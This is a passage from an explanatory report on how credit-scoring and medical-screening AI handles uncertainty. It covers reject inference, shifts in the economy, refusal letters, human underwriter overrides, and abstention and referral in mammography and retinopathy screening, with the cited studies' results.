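| Plus refused applicants, labelled by a model trained on approvals | 0.803 | 24.6% |
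| Approved applicants, reweighted to resemble all applicants | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Plus selected refused applicants (Kozodoi and colleagues' method) | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Treating every refused applicant as a defaulter seriously harmed performance. Letting a model label them by a fixed cut-off barely helped, because the model then trains on its own guesses as if they were facts. Kozodoi and colleagues' method is more selective. It first discards the refused applicants who differ most from approved ones, because predictions about them are least reliable, and those so similar to approved ones that they add little. A simple model then labels only the cases where it is most confident, and a more powerful model trains on the enlarged data. The process repeats until performance stops improving.

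Even this method reduced bad loans by less than two percentage points, and its inventors tested it on only one lender's data. They got a larger benefit from changing how the lender evaluates a model. Their procedure randomly assigns each refused applicant an outcome, using odds from an old credit score, then measures the model's performance on all applicants and averages the results over many repetitions. This cut the typical error in estimating the AUC from 0.12 to 0.01. By their calculations, using the procedure to decide how many applicants to approve could add up to 5.7 cents of profit per dollar lent, compared with 2.1 cents from the better training method.

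Reject inference still relies on assumptions about how refused applicants would have repaid. If loan officers refused applicants for reasons missing from the data, those applicants may differ from approved ones in ways that no relabelling can recover.

### Lending in order to learn

Approving a random sample of applicants supplies the missing outcomes directly, but it is expensive. Monedo's 1,967 random loans included roughly 530 more bad loans than the same number of ordinary approvals would have. Defaults also harm borrowers, leaving them with debts and a damaged credit record.

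The experiment costs less if it is limited to applicants just below the cut-off. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes approving a small share of the applicants a lender would normally refuse, provided they are above a minimum standard. Its analysis shows that a lender who never does this can end up with a cut-off that is too strict and selects too few people from minority groups.

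Using the earlier figures, suppose a model estimates a group's default risk at 12% and the lender approves 200 of its members as a trial. If the model is right, about 24 will default and the lender will lose 6,400. If the true risk is 6%, about 12 will default, and the lender will earn 6,800 and learn that it can earn an average of 34 on each similar applicant in the future. The trial is a good investment if there is a reasonable chance that the model is wrong and the lender expects many more similar applicants. But the lender learns nothing about people below the minimum standard, who may include some of the model's worst errors.

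In Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* (2021), Blattner recommends a similar approach. "If you're a bank, you could give loans to people and see who pays," she said, adding that some financial technology companies were already doing this.

### When the economy changes

When the economy changes, a credit model may rank applicants in the wrong order, or keep the order but get the overall level of risk wrong. The AUC measures only ranking, so it can stay the same while the lender loses money. For example, if a recession raises everyone's risk by half, an applicant scored at 8% has a true risk of 12%, and the lender loses 32 on average instead of gaining 12. To break even, the lender would have to refuse everyone scored above about 6%, but it could not tell this from the scores.

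Lenders find out late that a score was wrong. When default means falling 90 days behind within two years, a lender must wait two years for complete results. Albanesi and Vamossy built this delay into their tests, making their predictions for the second quarter of 2008 with a model trained on data from the second quarter of 2006. Their model's ranking stayed accurate through the 2007–09 crisis, while the conventional score's AUC dropped notably. Earlier work they cite found that mortgage delinquencies rose markedly during that crisis among borrowers with high credit scores. These were confident errors because the high scores had indicated a low risk of default.

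In August 2020, about 35% of banks surveyed by the Bank of England said that Covid had hurt the performance of their machine-learning models, according to *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021). The survey covered 26 banks and all uses of machine learning, not only lending, and it didn't measure how much performance fell.

In the United States, government support and payment holidays reduced missed payments, which raised credit scores. Many borrowers moved into better score categories although their underlying risk may not have changed. This can raise the default rate in every category, so that the same score corresponds to a higher risk than before. Suppose 100 people have low scores, 30 of them with a 10% risk of default and 70 with a 20% risk, while another 100 people with middling scores have a 5% risk. If the 30 safer people move up, the default rate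 rises from 17% to 20% in the low category and from 5% to about 6% in the middle category, even though nobody's risk has changed.

Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues (2024) examined this effect in *The Effects of Credit Score Migration*, after delinquencies on car loans to people with low scores reached their highest level since 2000 in the third quarter of 2023. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2025) found signs of it in credit card debt. Their model predicts the national delinquency rate, not individual defaults, and it predicted too few delinquencies after the pandemic. Much of the shortfall disappeared when they held the distribution of credit scores at its late-2019 level.

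Support programmes then ended and interest rates rose. The share of credit card balances at least 30 days overdue climbed from 2.8% at the end of 2022 to a peak of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2024, and was still 4.0% a year later, according to the Federal Reserve (2025). Among people with credit scores in the bottom fifth, the share of card accounts that became delinquent rose from 0.73% in April 2021 to 1.95% in December 2024, according to the Boston Fed's *Are Recently Issued Credit Card Accounts More Risky?* A model calibrated to the April 2021 rate would have predicted well under half of the later delinquencies, although April 2021 was an unusually good time.

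Higher interest rates were only part of the cause. *A Note on Recent Dynamics of Consumer Delinquency Rates* (Adams, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) reports that monthly payments on car loans rose by nearly 30% between 2020 and 2023, because both car prices and borrowing costs increased. It also points to growing card debt and looser lending standards. A borrower with the same credit record now faced a larger bill, so the relation between the record and the chance of default had changed. This goes beyond a covariate shift, in which only the mix of applicants changes.

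One remedy is to give the model economic data. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) tested this on US mortgages, using models developed on loans from 2015 and 2016 and evaluated on loans from 2020 and 2021. Economic data improved the predictions, but only by a quarter to a third as much as in a similar test on the 2008 crisis. In 2020, unemployment jumped to 14.8% and then fell within months, while the default rate hardly moved. Payment holidays also changed which borrowers were recorded as being in default, so the default records were not fully comparable with earlier ones.

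Upstart's AI model assesses borrowers for banks and investors. In *Update on Upstart's Credit Performance and Funding Model*, Girouard (2022), the company's chief executive, wrote that the model still separated safe borrowers from risky ones far better than a standard score, but could not realistically predict major economic events. He expected five quarterly batches of loans sold to institutional investors to earn less than their targets and 12 to earn more. These were the company's own forecasts, published when some of its investors were pulling back. Later, the model reacted to economic signals by approving fewer people, and Upstart arranged $2.9 billion of loans in a quarter when analysts had expected $3.3 billion. Girouard said the model was "overreacting", according to American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals*. If he was right, some of those refusals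 were mistakes, but they will be hard to find because a lender can't see whether the people it refused would have repaid, a problem known as selective labels.

### What a refusal letter leaves out

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses an application to give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Regulation B, which PYMNTS's *CFPB Final Rule on Credit Unchanged From Industry-Supported Proposal* calls the "operational rulebook" for credit decisions, sets out the detailed requirements.

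The reasons a lender gives for refusing a loan don't have to include how uncertain the risk estimate was. "Limited credit experience" could mean that people with short credit histories often default, or that the model had too little data to estimate the applicant's risk well. Two applicants refused at an estimated risk of 10% may get the same letter even if one's true risk is close to 10% and the other's could be anywhere from 4% to 16%. The second applicant has much more to gain from sending bank statements or applying elsewhere, but can't know this from the letter. Albanesi and Vamossy note that the companies that produce credit scores must disclose the four most important factors behind them but don't have to publish anything about the scores' accuracy.

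The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended Regulation B in 2026 but kept the duty to give reasons. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the changes, which took effect on 21 July, narrow the ban on discouraging applicants, add restrictions on credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, and eliminate the "effects test". Under that test, a lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results even if the lender did not intend to discriminate.

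The CFPB says in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) that the amendments clarify what the Act requires. Consumer lawyers at the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) say the amendments contradict 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, the courts and regulators. The change matters for noisy credit scores because a lender can apply one score and one cut-off to everyone and still wrongly refuse more minority applicants, which is the harm Blattner and Nelson describe. This harm needs no intent, and Regulation B no longer treats such unequal results as grounds for a violation.

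## Sending uncertain loan applications to human underwriters

When a model's prediction about a loan applicant is uncertain, the lender can pass the application to a human underwriter, who decides whether to lend and on what terms. This improves decisions only if underwriters do better than the model on those applications. The model's poor record on them doesn't show that underwriters do better, because the applications may be just as hard for people.

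The assumption is most plausible when underwriters can get information the model doesn't have, for example by phoning an employer or asking about a gap in income. An underwriter who only reads the same form has to assess the same information by judgement instead of calculation.

### Who gets sent to review

*When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) describes how US car lenders sort applications. Software approves some, rejects others and refers the rest to a credit analyst. It refers an application if the terms fall outside the limits for automatic approval, or if the data are incomplete or inconsistent, for example when a Social Security number doesn't match the address. The analyst doesn't get a full explanation of the software's decision, but can call the dealer about a doubtful entry, ask for a larger deposit, or notice that a low credit score reflects an old bankruptcy.

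The software typically rejects applicants with low scores or heavy debts outright, so no analyst reviews their applications. If some of these rejections are confident errors, referral can't correct them. The lender is also unlikely to discover these errors, because refused applicants leave no repayment record.

Lenders could instead refer applications by the model's uncertainty, but the usual measures may select the wrong ones. One common measure is entropy, which for two possible outcomes peaks at 1 bit when each has a 50% chance. In the earlier lending example, a loan was profitable on average only if the risk of default was below 9.1%. An applicant exactly at that cut-off has an entropy of 0.44 bits, while an applicant with a 30% risk has 0.88 bits. If a lender referred the highest-entropy applications, its underwriters would review applicants whose risk is far above the cut-off and miss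 the borderline ones.

### Two million car-loan applications

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) contains the largest direct comparison of human and automated underwriting. In 2013, one of the ten largest US car lenders introduced automated underwriting while keeping its human underwriters. The lender randomly assigned each application to one or the other, with equal chances. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships were assigned this way, and about 140,000 of them became loans.

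The software was simple by current standards. Jansen and colleagues explain that it put each applicant's risk factors into a regression equation. The human underwriters followed written guidelines that sorted applicants into risk tiers, each with its own interest rate. These were expensive, risky loans, with an average interest rate of about 19% and a default rate of about 23%.

The software's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more profit per dollar lent than the underwriters' loans, which earned 26.4%. The software's loans also had a 1.6-point lower default rate. Their interest rates were 0.44 points higher, so part of the lender's extra profit came from charging borrowers more.

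The software's advantage was largest among the riskier applicants:

| Applicants | Software's lead in profit (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Highest quarter by credit score | 1.9 |
| Lowest quarter by credit score | 4.1 |
| Lowest quarter by debt relative to income | 1.3 |
| Highest quarter by debt relative to income | 3.6 |

Jansen and colleagues also measured each loan's complexity, which they defined as the expected size of the error in forecasting whether it would default and estimated from more than 15 years of earlier loans. A lender would want a similar measure for choosing which applications to refer, because it identifies those on which a model is likely to be most wrong. The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that underwriters and software performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans. On complex and risky ones, the underwriters' results fell sharply while the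 software's stayed fairly stable. Deferring the hard cases to these underwriters would therefore have cost the lender money.

The underwriters' pay may explain some of this. In her discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, Indarte (2021) reports that they earned an average of $41 per contract, plus a quarterly payment based on how their loans performed. Risky borrowers needed an exception and paid a higher interest rate if their loan exceeded 125% of the car's value, so underwriters competing with other lenders had a reason to keep loans just under that limit. Such loans were 8 percentage points more likely to default within three years if a person had approved them. Indarte asks whether complex loans are easier to manipulate, in which case the result would reflect bad incentives more than limited ability.

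Indarte also points out that the data leave out rejected applicants, which makes it harder to check that the random assignment worked. The loans are also harder to compare because the software and the underwriters approved different people and offered different rates, so their borrowers may have differed even though their applicants didn't. The experiment is a good test of which process earned the lender more, but a weaker test of which assessed a given applicant better.

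### Suppliers with a slider

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, found a benefit from human judgement. They studied 428 suppliers that offer trade credit, which lets customers pay for goods later. The suppliers subscribed to Credit2B, a service whose neural network predicts whether a customer will pay on time and recommends a credit limit. On 30 November 2018, Credit2B gave about half of the suppliers, chosen at random, an on-screen slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit, and told them to use it if they had private information about a customer.

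Suppliers with the slider moved further from the recommendations than the others. They didn't lend more overall, but made many small cuts and fewer but larger increases, which suggests they mainly used the slider to back customers they thought the model had underrated. Over the next two months, the share of their credit that customers failed to pay on time fell by 13% more than in the comparison group. Trade credit usually carries no interest, so the study measured sales orders instead of loan profits. Orders grew 68% more for suppliers with the slider.

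The improvement in payments came almost entirely from private companies without social media accounts, the customers the model had the least information about. For listed companies, and for private companies that used social media, the two groups of suppliers did equally well. Discretion made payment worse among customers that several suppliers were competing for. Costello and colleagues suggest that the suppliers accepted more risk to win sales, but their order data don't show which customers placed the extra orders.

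*Technology is changing lending* (Sutherland, 2020) questions whether the experiment tested discretion. Every supplier could already depart from the recommended limits, and before the experiment the average difference between the limit and the actual loan was over 50%. The slider may only have reminded suppliers of a freedom they already had. Sutherland also notes that the adjustments were larger for new customers than for old ones, even though suppliers should know old customers better. Costello and colleagues reply that suppliers do much of their research when a relationship begins, which is also when the model has few transactions to learn from.

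### Why the two experiments differ

The people in the two experiments had different information. Suppliers may visit their customers' premises, see their orders and hear about their plans, so they often know things that aren't in the model's data. The car-loan underwriters mostly had a credit report and an application form, which the software had too. Many of the complex car loans were probably unpredictable to everyone, but for the companies without social media accounts, the model lacked facts that their suppliers could provide.

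The suppliers also risked their own company's money and chose which recommendations to change. The car lender's underwriters got half of all applications, whether or not they had anything to add, and most of them worked for a fee per contract. The car-loan experiment therefore compared people with software, while the slider experiment compared smaller and larger amounts of human discretion over the software's recommendations.

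In both experiments, human judgement did worst where people were competing for business, which was just under the 125% limit in one and among sought-after customers in the other. Neither experiment tested referral based on the model's own confidence score, so both are indirect evidence about it.

### Officers who overrule the model

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese company that had replaced human lending decisions with fully automated ones and then, in mid-2023, began combining the two. The company brought people back because its AI was rejecting too many applicants after regulators capped interest rates. The AI now recommends whether to lend, how much and at what rate. A loan officer then meets the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision.

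The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans the officers approved in 2024. The researchers estimate that the officers' decisions earned less than the AI's recommendations would have, by an average of about 0.5% of the loan amount. The median difference was close to zero, and the officers did better in 52% of cases. These figures cover only approved loans, so they don't show whether the officers were right to refuse other applicants.

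Officers added more value when their notes mentioned private facts that are hard to put into a database, such as support from the applicant's family or the reason for a lawsuit. They added less when they had a personal connection to the applicant, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or lacked experience in the applicant's industry. Complexity and tiredness explained far more of the variation in the value officers added than private facts did. In July 2024, the company began explicitly judging officers on defaults as well as loan volume. Private facts then added more value and most of the incentive problems shrank, but complexity and tiredness did more harm, perhaps because the job had become more demanding.

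*The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University and his co-authors, tested a way to make overrides more accurate. Lu told ASU News in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that some loan evaluators could see the main reasons behind the algorithm's recommendation and others couldn't. Evaluators who saw the reasons didn't disagree with the algorithm much more often, but their disagreements were more likely to be right. The best overrides came when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict one another. Evaluators who disagreed too often made decisions worse.

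Together, the evaluators and the algorithm outperformed either alone, wrongly refusing fewer good applicants without approving significantly more bad ones. The algorithm was already very accurate, so the gain came from a small number of corrected mistakes. This kind of review could catch some confident errors that referral by confidence score would miss, because a contradiction in the reasons can appear even when the score is high.

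### Underwriters during the pandemic

The experiments described so far weren't designed to test models during a sudden change in the economy, when their training data become a poor guide. Khoei examined this using US car loans made from 2018 to 2022. Two lenders, Nissan's and Volkswagen's finance companies, were noticeably more likely to use automated underwriting for applicants just above certain credit scores than for those just below. The two groups are otherwise similar, so Khoei could attribute a difference in their defaults to the underwriting method.

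Before the pandemic, automated and human approval performed about equally well near these scores. Khoei estimates that after it began, automated loans became 3.6 percentage points more likely than human-approved ones to default within a year, and 14.3 points more likely within three years. Human-approved loans became smaller and shorter relative to automated ones, which suggests that underwriters had grown more cautious. They may also have given less weight to credit scores that payment holidays had inflated.

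The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. Only 2.7% of loans in the sample defaulted within three years, so an effect of 14.3 points is surprisingly large. Crossing one of the score thresholds raised the chance of automated underwriting by only about 8 points, so the method scales up a small difference in defaults, along with any error in it, to estimate the effect of full automation. But a separate comparison supports the direction of the result. Loans from lenders that had automated all their underwriting deteriorated relative to loans from lenders that used both automated and human underwriting, especially among borrowers with low incomes or low credit scores.

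This is some of the best evidence for keeping human underwriters, because it concerns the conditions in which a model's confidence is least reliable. Lenders with both methods sent somewhat more applications to people after the pandemic began, but they couldn't take full advantage of human underwriting because their underwriters had little spare time and hiring was slow. Waymo had a similar shortage of remote staff during the San Francisco blackout, when many cars needed help at once.

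### Which groups the model declines to judge

Abstention can raise a model's average accuracy while widening the accuracy gap between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues showed this on five image and text datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021). For some groups, accuracy fell as the model abstained more often.

Abstention's effect on a group's accuracy depends on how confident the model is when it is right and when it is wrong. Raising the confidence threshold removes both correct and incorrect answers. If the model tends to be more confident in its correct answers for a group, abstention removes errors faster and accuracy rises. But if the model is wrong about most members of a group, it may be more confident in its errors, so abstention removes correct answers faster and accuracy falls. Jones and colleagues proved that, for symmetric distributions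 of confidence with a certain regular shape, the dividing line between these outcomes is 50% accuracy before any abstention.

The table shows an invented example in which confidence follows a bell curve with the same spread in each group and the model applies one threshold to everyone.

| Accuracy with no abstention | Share of cases still answered | Accuracy among those cases |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 62% | 98% |
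| 60% | 33% | 68% |
| 40% | 33% | 32% |

The gap between the best and worst groups grows from 50 points to 66. The model also answers far fewer cases in the two less accurate groups, so more of their members go to the fallback.

Jones and colleagues defined groups by combining a characteristic with the correct answer, such as men with blond hair, for a model that had learned to associate blond hair with women. The lending equivalent might be people with a past bankruptcy who would now repay. A credit model could easily be confidently wrong about most of them, though it is unlikely to be wrong about most members of a whole ethnic group.

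Later research has focused on preventing this. Jones and colleagues found that abstention improved accuracy in every group if they first trained the model to perform about equally well on all of them. Lee, Bu and colleagues, in *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency* (2021), proposed a training method that makes a given confidence score mean the same thing in each group. Both approaches need data on group membership, which lenders often don't have or aren't allowed to use.

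A higher referral rate can help a group if reviewers make fewer mistakes than the model, or harm it if they make more. Suppose a lender sends 100 of every 1,000 majority applicants and 250 of every 1,000 minority applicants to review, and the model would get 30% of the referred cases in each group wrong. If reviewers get only 20% wrong, review prevents 10 mistakes per 1,000 majority applicants and 25 per 1,000 minority applicants. If they get 40% wrong, review adds 10 and 25 mistakes instead. Reviewer accuracy therefore matters most for the group whose applications the model is least certain about. A lender could also use uncertainty as a pretext for refusing people it doesn't want to serve.

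### Withholding a prediction or showing it with a warning

A lender that sends a case to review also has to decide whether the reviewer should see the model's prediction. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares two designs. In selective abstention, the system withholds uncertain predictions and the person decides unaided. In selective friction, the person sees every prediction, and uncertain ones carry a yellow warning flag. The paper is a legal analysis built around a hypothetical credit model, and it concludes that selective friction is easier to defend under the UK's Equality Act 2010.

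The Act prohibits direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Sargeant and colleagues think neither design is likely to break this rule. A prediction's uncertainty depends on many things, including data quality and how well the model fits, so it is too loosely connected to any one protected characteristic.

Indirect discrimination is the greater risk. It occurs when a neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. If predictions are more often uncertain for minority applicants, withholding uncertain predictions will send more of those applicants to loan officers who decide without the model's help. These applicants may wait longer, and their results will depend more on which officer they get.

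The lender could argue that it is trying to reduce mistakes, but it would then need evidence that unaided officers make fewer of them and that no less discriminatory method would work. Sargeant and colleagues name three alternatives: recalibrating the model, using different thresholds for different groups, and showing the prediction with a warning. Using different thresholds could create its own legal problem if the lender treated individuals differently because of their race or sex, since direct discrimination generally has no such defence.

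The warning is easier to justify as proportionate because everyone goes through the same process and the officer keeps the model's information. These features wouldn't protect a lender whose officers responded to the flags in a biased way. The most worrying case is an applicant with a tentatively favourable prediction, because an officer who counts the flag against the applicant may refuse a loan that the model alone would have granted.

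Sargeant and colleagues acknowledge that warnings may not improve decisions. Officers may ignore them, particularly if they appear too often, or follow the prediction anyway because it was the first number they saw. To support their doubts about human overrides, they cite a 2023 study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang as evidence about lenders, but that study was of bail judges in the United States. It found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Results from the lending studies are more mixed.

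Those studies offer some support for showing underwriters the prediction. The car lender's underwriters worked without the software's answer and fell furthest behind on complex loans, which suggests that withholding it may hurt. But the Chinese loan officers always saw the AI's recommendation, and complexity still reduced the value they added. To settle the question, a lender would have to randomly show or withhold the prediction on uncertain applications and track repayment, which none of these studies did.

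### What the law requires of the human

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A lender may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the applicant has given explicit consent. When the lender relies on the contract or consent, it must let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

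In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant a loan. The court rejected the argument that the bureau only calculates scores and the lender makes the decision. A lender therefore can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee make the final decision if that employee normally follows the score. In 2025 the court added, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to assess them.

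The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive goes further for the loans it covers. Its rules, due to apply from 20 November 2026, let a consumer request human intervention whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person also took part. The consumer can ask for an explanation, express a view and request a review of the decision.

The EU's AI Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Developers must design them so that a person can understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, and override them. Lenders must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

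UK law has become more permissive. Sargeant and colleagues explain that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally lets lenders make fully automated decisions unless they use especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Lenders must tell applicants about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These safeguards apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The government can define that phrase, and the SCHUFA ruling doesn't bind UK courts.

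This gives lenders a reason to add a reviewer who changes nothing, since even a token review might release them from the safeguards. Sargeant and colleagues recommend that lenders record how uncertain the model was, whether the system issued a warning, and why the officer agreed or disagreed. These records would also let a lender check whether its officers make better decisions than the model on the cases referred to them, at least for the loans the lender makes.

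## Medical screening: abstention and referral in clinics

Screening programmes, which look for disease in people without symptoms, have tested abstention and referral on hundreds of thousands of patients. Researchers can measure the results more easily than in lending because specialists already read every image, biopsies confirm or rule out cancer in the women a programme calls back, and many of the cancers that everyone missed come to light within a few years.

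Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, followed 115,973 women for 39 months after a mammogram (a breast X-ray) in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The original screening found 876 of the women's 2,001 cancers, another 336 appeared between screening rounds, and the next round found 789. Some of the later cancers were probably invisible at the first screening, but a study that stops there can't count the ones that software or radiologists could have seen and missed.

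### A label only for the clear cases

In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist, and the group decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues studied what happened when radiologists could also use software called Vara MG. Their study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023.

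The software labels only the examinations it scores as clearly normal or clearly suspicious. One model, tuned to miss few cancers, tags nearly 60% of examinations as "normal". A second model, tuned to raise few false alarms, picks out the most suspicious 1.5% for a "safety net". The remaining 40% or so get no label, and radiologists read them as usual.

The safety net activates only after a radiologist has finished reading an examination, so it can't influence the first reading. If the radiologist calls the examination unsuspicious but the system found it suspicious, an alert marks the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to look again. The radiologist can accept or reject the suggestion.

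Ordinary confidence scores would be almost useless here. Only about 6 in 1,000 women had cancer, so software that labeled every woman "no cancer" would be right 99.4% of the time. A normal tag is useful only if it indicates a risk far below 6 in 1,000. Radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 examinations that the software classed as normal, or 0.17 per 1,000, which is about one thirty-sixth of the overall rate.

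### What PRAIM found

An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two radiologists used the software. There were 260,739 AI-supported examinations and 201,079 in the comparison group. The table gives the main results after statistical adjustment.

| | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
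| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 17.9% | 14.9% |

The detection rate was 17.6% higher with the software (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The small difference in recalls could be due to chance.

The safety net showed 2,233 alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About 38% of these recalled women had cancer, a much higher share than in ordinary recalls. Eisemann and colleagues count the 204 as cancers that radiologists would otherwise have missed, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts flagged real cancers.

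The software also made confident errors. In the AI-supported group, radiologists found 20 cancers in examinations tagged normal. They found them only because they still read those examinations, though for a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for unlabelled ones. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software, with 15% fewer recalls and 56.7% less reading. This calculation can't include cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

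PRAIM's main weakness is that radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination and could see the normal tags before choosing. Some read the normal-tagged examinations with it and switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because the usual program had better tools for suspicious images. The AI-supported group therefore had easier cases, and the researchers had to change their planned analysis. They gave most weight to comparisons in which the same pair of radiologists, given the same kind of tag, might have read with or without the software.

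The adjustment made a large difference. In the raw figures, detection was only about 8% higher with the software, and recalls were also higher, at 44.5 per 1,000 with the software compared with 38.4 without it. Several checks supported the adjusted figures, including one that tested for an effect where there should have been none and found almost none. Still, no adjustment is as reliable as random assignment, and some of the researchers worked for Vara, which sells the software.

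Detecting more cancers is also not always better. Of the extra cancers found, one per 1,000 women, about 60% were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. Finding it can save a life or lead to needless surgery. Measuring how often each happens takes two to three years of follow-up.

### Trials that removed the choice

The Swedish MASAI trial avoided PRAIM's selection problem by randomly assigning 105,934 women to either software-assisted screening or the standard two readings. In the software-assisted group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

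Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The rate was 12% lower with the software, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore shows that the software didn't make interval cancers much more common, but it doesn't show whether the software prevents any.

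Screening with the software found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that an earlier analysis of the trial found a 44% reduction in reading work. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from referral and how much from those marks.

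A Spanish trial went further and let AI software clear low-risk mammograms with no human reading. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) compared this procedure and the usual one on the same 31,301 women, so differences between groups of women couldn't distort the results. Radiologists' work fell by 63.6%, and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000. But recalls rose by 14.8%, more than the limit the trial had set in advance. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that they rose from 4.8% to 5.5% of women. Detection and recalls both rose with ordinary mammograms but stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast.

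### Photographs the software refused

The breast-screening software had digital X-rays from specialist equipment. A 2020 study of eye clinics in Thailand showed how abstention can fail when the images are worse. The clinics screened for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to specialists elsewhere, and results could take up to 10 weeks. Google's software could grade a photograph within minutes.

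For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the system. They found that the software required better images than the clinics could always produce. It refused to grade photographs below a set standard, so it abstained based on the input instead of a confidence score. It rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to the technology news site Fudzilla (2020). Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

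When the software rejected a photograph, the patient was referred to a specialist. This frustrated nurses when they could see no sign of disease in the picture, and they spent time retaking or editing photographs to get a result. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reported that some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because of the cost of travelling to a follow-up appointment. The possibility of a referral therefore kept some patients from being screened at all.

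Abstention can leave more patients untreated than the software's errors do. Suppose a clinic photographs 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have disease that needs treatment. The software rejects the photographs of 200 patients, 20 of whom have the disease. It grades the other 800, 80 of whom have the disease, and detects 90% of those cases, missing 8. The clinic refers the 200 ungraded patients to a hospital, which is an unnecessary journey for 180 of them. If half of the 200 don't go, 10 patients with the disease go untreated. A report of the software's accuracy on the photographs it graded would leave out these 10 patients.

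An earlier validation in Thailand, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), tested the software on 25,326 images, all of them gradable. That is a fair test of how well the software grades, but it leaves out the patients for whom the software gives no answer.

*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* describes how Google later had specialists review ungradable photographs before anyone referred the patient, which spared some people the travel and missed work. A specialist can often get useful information from a photograph that falls below a fixed quality standard, and the patient doesn't have to be present.

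*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a larger Thai trial, in which clinics screened 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. The software was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease, and regional specialists checked every image as a safeguard. Clinics referred 31.5% of the patients, but this figure combines referrals for disease, ungradable images and poor eyesight, so it doesn't show how many came from abstention alone.

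### Another country's patients

Diabetic eye disease also became a standard benchmark for referral under distribution shift. For *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) trained networks on 35,126 American retinal photographs to recognise disease serious enough for a specialist. They then "referred" a growing share of test cases, starting with the most uncertain, and measured performance on the rest. If the uncertainty estimates are good, performance should rise as the referred share grows.

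The country shift used 2,929 photographs from India, which were noisier and came from different patients and cameras. Band and colleagues compared twelve ways of estimating uncertainty. An ordinary network gives one softmax output. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network several times with random parts switched off and averages the results, while a deep ensemble averages separately trained networks. Mean-field variational inference learns a range of plausible values for each of the network's internal numbers. The rank-1 method does this for a small set of multipliers, which takes less computation. The table shows the AUC (0.5 is random guessing).

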